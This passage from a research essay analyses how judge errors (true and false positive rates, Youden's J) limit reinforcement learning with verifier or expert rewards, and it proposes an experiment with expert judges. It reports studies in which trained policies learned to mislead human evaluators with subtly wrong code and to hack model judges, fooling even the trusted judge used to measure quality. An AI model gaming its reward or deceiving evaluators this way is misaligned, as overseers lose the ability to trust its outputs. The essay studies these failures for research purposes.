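That is still positive, but harder problems reduce the TPR as well. Gupta and Joshi found that verifiers rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. *Variation in Verification* found a likely reason. A verifier often works out its own answer and compares it with the one it is judging, so it rejects correct work when its own answer is wrong. It may also accept work that makes the same mistake.

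A judge in that position can have a negative J. The study reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, and equals (1 + J)/2. On hard mathematics it levelled off at around 0.65 for the more capable verifiers, so J was about 0.3. On hard questions about reasoning in ordinary language it was below 0.5, so J was negative. The frontier illustration with J = −0.1 is therefore plausible, at least for model judges.

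These measurements used fixed sets of answers, with no policy trained against the verifiers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer verifier would do better on the same problems, but the generators it has to judge have also improved. When the reward comes from an expert-level judge, the generator keeps improving while the judge's ability stays fixed.

### Human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's verdicts with known answers before and after training a model on human feedback. After training, the model was better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. On programming tasks, it learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. The researchers used ordinary training methods and did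 not ask the model to deceive anyone.

The models in that study are long out of date, and its evaluators weren't leading specialists with weeks to spend on one proof. The study matters mainly because it shows that human judges make errors that a policy can learn to cause. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers automatically computed rewards, so its later evidence comes from programs and model judges instead of people.

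One later result with model judges gives reason to doubt that a better judge will solve the problem. Policies hacked judges of every size that did not reason before answering. Judges that did reason seemed to hold up better, but the policies trained on them had learned to fool the separate, more trusted judge that the researchers used to measure true quality. One policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test this way. If the most trusted judge available is an expert panel, a policy could learn to fool it too without anyone noticing.

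### Undetectable errors

Even without reward hacking, a judge's blind spots can stop progress. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, 40% contain errors the judge usually catches, and 10% contain errors it can't detect. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 90% of those with undetectable errors and 10% of the rest. Its FPR is 0.26, so J is fairly high, at 0.9 − 0.26 = 0.64.

Training removes the detectable errors first, so undetectable ones make up a growing share of the wrong answers. As that share grows, the FPR climbs towards 0.9 and J falls to 0. If correct answers and undetectable errors stay in their original ratio of five to one, accuracy stops improving at 83%. Rad and colleagues note that TPR and FPR can change during training, but their prediction that noise affects only the speed of training depends on J staying positive.

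The ratio may not stay fixed. In a fuller version of their model, the most common of several correct approaches eventually displaces the others. An undetectable error earns the same reward as a correct answer, so presumably whichever is more common would displace the other. In this example that would probably be the correct answers, but on a frontier problem, where a subtle error may be far more common than the right answer, it would be the error.

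Answer checkers have this kind of blind spot for reasoning. *Cliff* (2026) describes training in which a teacher model read the whole solution while an automatic checker compared only the final answer. The two agreed 85% to 90% of the time, and in some of the remaining cases the checker accepted solutions that the teacher judged to be flawed. A reward from that checker can't correct such reasoning, however long training lasts. (The teacher makes mistakes too, so not every disagreement was a real flaw.)

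*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points to a general statistical limit on how well any verifier can separate valid from invalid outputs, which is set by the differences between them. An expert judge can use only the differences they can detect. False rejections can also leave a permanent gap in what a policy learns if they cover a whole kind of answer. If every reviewer had shared Pauling's view of Shechtman's diffraction pattern, a policy trained on their judgements would never have received a reward for the correct interpretation.

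### Correct answers that the policy never produces

Even with a perfect judge, RLVR has a sampling limit, because training can only make an answer more likely after the policy has produced it at least once. If the policy never gives a correct answer to a question, p is 1, the factor (1 − p)² is 0, and nothing changes.

The limit is less strict in practice than in the equation, which treats each question separately. A network uses the same weights for every question, so learning to solve moderately hard problems can raise its chance of solving harder ones from practically zero to a level that training can improve. AlphaProof's developers used this effect when they trained it on variations of the hardest problems. But a person or program has to supply the intermediate problems.

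### Limited budgets

Errors that only slow training are less worrying if the developer has time to wait. The slowdown compared with a perfect judge, given by the equation, depends heavily on how rare correct answers are. Both judges in this table have J = 0.6.

| Share of attempts that are correct | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 | TPR 0.6, FPR 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times slower | 1.5 times slower |
| 10% | 2.7 times slower | 1.3 times slower |
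| 1% | 7.7 times slower | 1.3 times slower |
| 0.1% | 24 times slower | 1.3 times slower |

When correct answers are rare, false acceptances far outnumber the few deserved rewards, while false rejections have little effect. Even with a perfect judge, progress is about 4,000 times slower when one attempt in a thousand is correct than when half are. A further 24-fold slowdown could easily exceed any budget. So an error that affects only speed in theory can still determine whether a policy ever learns to solve a frontier problem.

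Many developers also penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point, to keep training stable. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Weakening the reward signal moves that point back towards the starting model, so more training steps won't close the gap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with such a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, in which random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may be due to the study's unusual training settings.

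### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If training could only bring out what a model already knows, the accuracy of the reward would matter less. Researchers test whether training is limited in this way by comparing how often a model succeeds on a single attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in many attempts. If training raises the first rate but not the second, it has mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

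In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training with error-free rewards raised Qwen3-1.7B's success on one attempt from 53.3% to 85.6%, but its success within 16 attempts fell slightly, from 93.8% to 91.0%. OLMo3-7B improved on both measures, from 28.3% to 93.5% on one attempt and from 81.0% to 96.2% within 16. These starting figures come from sampling with fairly little variation. With more varied sampling, the untrained Qwen model's success within 16 attempts was only 86.2%, so whether training raised or lowered it depends on the settings. OLMo might also have solved the problems it missed in 16 attempts before training if it had been given a thousand.

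Experiments with random rewards support the sceptics. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes a mathematics model that improved by 15 points or more on MATH-500 even when its rewards were random or otherwise broken. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Random rewards (J = 0) contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve those problems.

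The gains mostly did not appear in other model families, and researchers still disagree about what caused them. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies tendencies the model already has. Another is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. This possible contamination also casts some doubt on the finding that training still works when 40% of rewards are flipped, because that result came from a related Qwen model on the same benchmark.

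So reinforcement learning clearly makes models more reliable at tasks they can already do some of the time, and there is some evidence that it also enables them to do new ones. The published studies are a weak basis for a firmer conclusion. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few use models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Frontier developers train much larger models for much longer and publish few details, so the balance between the two effects could be different in their models.

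### An experiment with expert judges

None of these studies trains a capable policy on specialists' verdicts and follows it past the point where the specialists start to fail. An experiment could do this with research-level mathematics questions whose answers a long computation can confirm but an expert can't easily work out. The experts would read each solution without knowing the answer. The developers would train three copies of the same model:

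1. The first gets its reward from the confirmed answers.
2. The second gets its reward from a grader trained on the experts' verdicts, since experts can't read every output.
3. The third gets its reward from the confirmed answers with random errors added, so that its TPR and FPR match the grader's throughout training.

If errors only slow training, the second and third copies should both catch up with the first when developers train them for longer. If the third catches up but the second levels off below it, the kind of error is limiting training, rather than the error rate. If both level off at the same point, the overall error rate or a training penalty is the more likely cause.

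The experts would also judge new outputs from the second copy at ten stages of training. Judging 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions at each stage would take 2,000 judgements, or about a year's work for one person at an hour each. This would measure J to within about 0.14 at each stage, which is enough to detect a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 but not to tell a slightly positive J from a slightly negative one. If J fell just as the second copy levelled off, that would be strong evidence that training stopped improving the copy at the point where the experts could no longer tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

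The developers would need to sample each question many times before training and analyse separately those the model never solved. Otherwise they could confuse the sampling limit with the judges' errors. They would also need several model families and questions written after the models' training data ended. Experts should separately record any flawed argument that reaches the right answer, because otherwise a justified objection would count as a false rejection. The results would apply most directly to questions with definite answers and would be a weaker guide to judgements of importance or design, where there is no exact check on the experts.
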